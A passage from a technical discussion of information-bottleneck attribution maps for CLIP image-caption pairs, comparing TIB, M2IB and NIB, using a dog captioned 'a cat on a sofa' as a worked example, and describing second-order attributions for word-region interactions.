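| One detail wrong | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 11.8 |

TIB has the highest overlap for all three kinds of caption, and M2IB ranks above NIB. But the test can't show whether TIB suppresses maps for bad captions. It rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1 before measuring overlap, so a faint map and a strong one with the same pattern get the same result.

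Learning the variance also helps with the original captions. When Huang, Liu and Jiao replaced the learned variance with a fixed one, the share of pairs whose similarity rose under the map fell by 4.2 percentage points for original captions, 3.8 for those with missing details and 4.1 for those with a wrong detail. The loss of similarity, however, got worse mainly for the altered captions.

The paper gives a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 1 for M2IB. This raises the same doubt as the low rate reported for the LSTM. From IBA's usual starting value, ten updates at a rate of 0.01 would lower λ only from 0.9933 to 0.9926.

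The variance seems useful as a warning that a pair is unreliable. Discarding the fifth of pairs with the highest variance improved the results of other methods too, raising M2IB's overlap from 14.2 to 15.1. The variance also distinguished difficult captions from wrong ones. With further optimisation, it fell for captions that a language model had rewritten in vaguer words that still fitted the picture, but stayed high for captions with a wrong detail. A low similarity might give much the same warning, but the paper doesn't include it in its comparison of ways to rank pairs by reliability.

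### A dog with the caption "a cat on a sofa"

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, its caption is "a cat on a sofa", and their similarity is the sum of the features' contributions. The sofa contributes 0.15. Features that dogs and cats share, such as fur, contribute 0.10, and features found only in dogs, such as the shape of the muzzle, contribute −0.05. The total is 0.20.

M2IB would tend to keep the sofa and the shared features and replace the muzzle's features with noise, which raises the similarity to 0.25. The map then marks both the sofa and the dog. This shows only that the dog's fur fits the caption better than noise does, though a viewer might conclude that CLIP had mistaken the dog for a cat. The text map is just as ambiguous, because "cat" can score high if a caption with a cat is closer to the photograph than one with noise in place of the animal.

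If the dog's features all lie in the same patches, NIB gives the sofa 0.15 and the dog 0.05. The dog then looks almost irrelevant, although it contains strong evidence both for and against the caption. TIB may assign the pair a high variance, which suggests that the caption is wrong but doesn't identify the wrong word.

Tests that score a map higher when similarity rises make this problem worse. On this pair, a map can score well by hiding the muzzle, which is the best evidence that the caption is wrong.

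Scoring a second caption would show whether CLIP misidentifies the dog as a cat. If "a dog on a sofa" has a similarity of 0.30, CLIP scores the correct caption higher, even if the map for the wrong one looked convincing. The user could also fit the mask to the difference between the two similarities. The sofa contributes about equally to both, so the mask would largely exclude it and keep the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. The two captions would in effect be class labels, so IBA's original cross-entropy loss would work again.

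To find which word conflicts with which part of the picture, we need scores for pairs of features. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute them by applying integrated gradients to both encoders. For image feature x_i and text feature t_j, the score is

A_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(t_j − t′_j) Σ_k J_ki K_kj

The baselines x′ and t′ are a black image and a text of padding tokens. J_ki is the average slope of the k-th entry of the image's vector with respect to x_i along the path from the baseline, and K_kj is the corresponding average for the text. If the baselines have almost no similarity to anything, the scores add up to roughly S.

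In the example, "sofa" and the sofa would get a positive score, while "cat" and the dog's muzzle could get a negative one. An ordinary image map adds up the scores for all the words, so it can't separate the match from the mismatch. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match objects with the corresponding words and penalise mismatches, but this ability varies greatly between kinds of object and declines on unfamiliar types of images.
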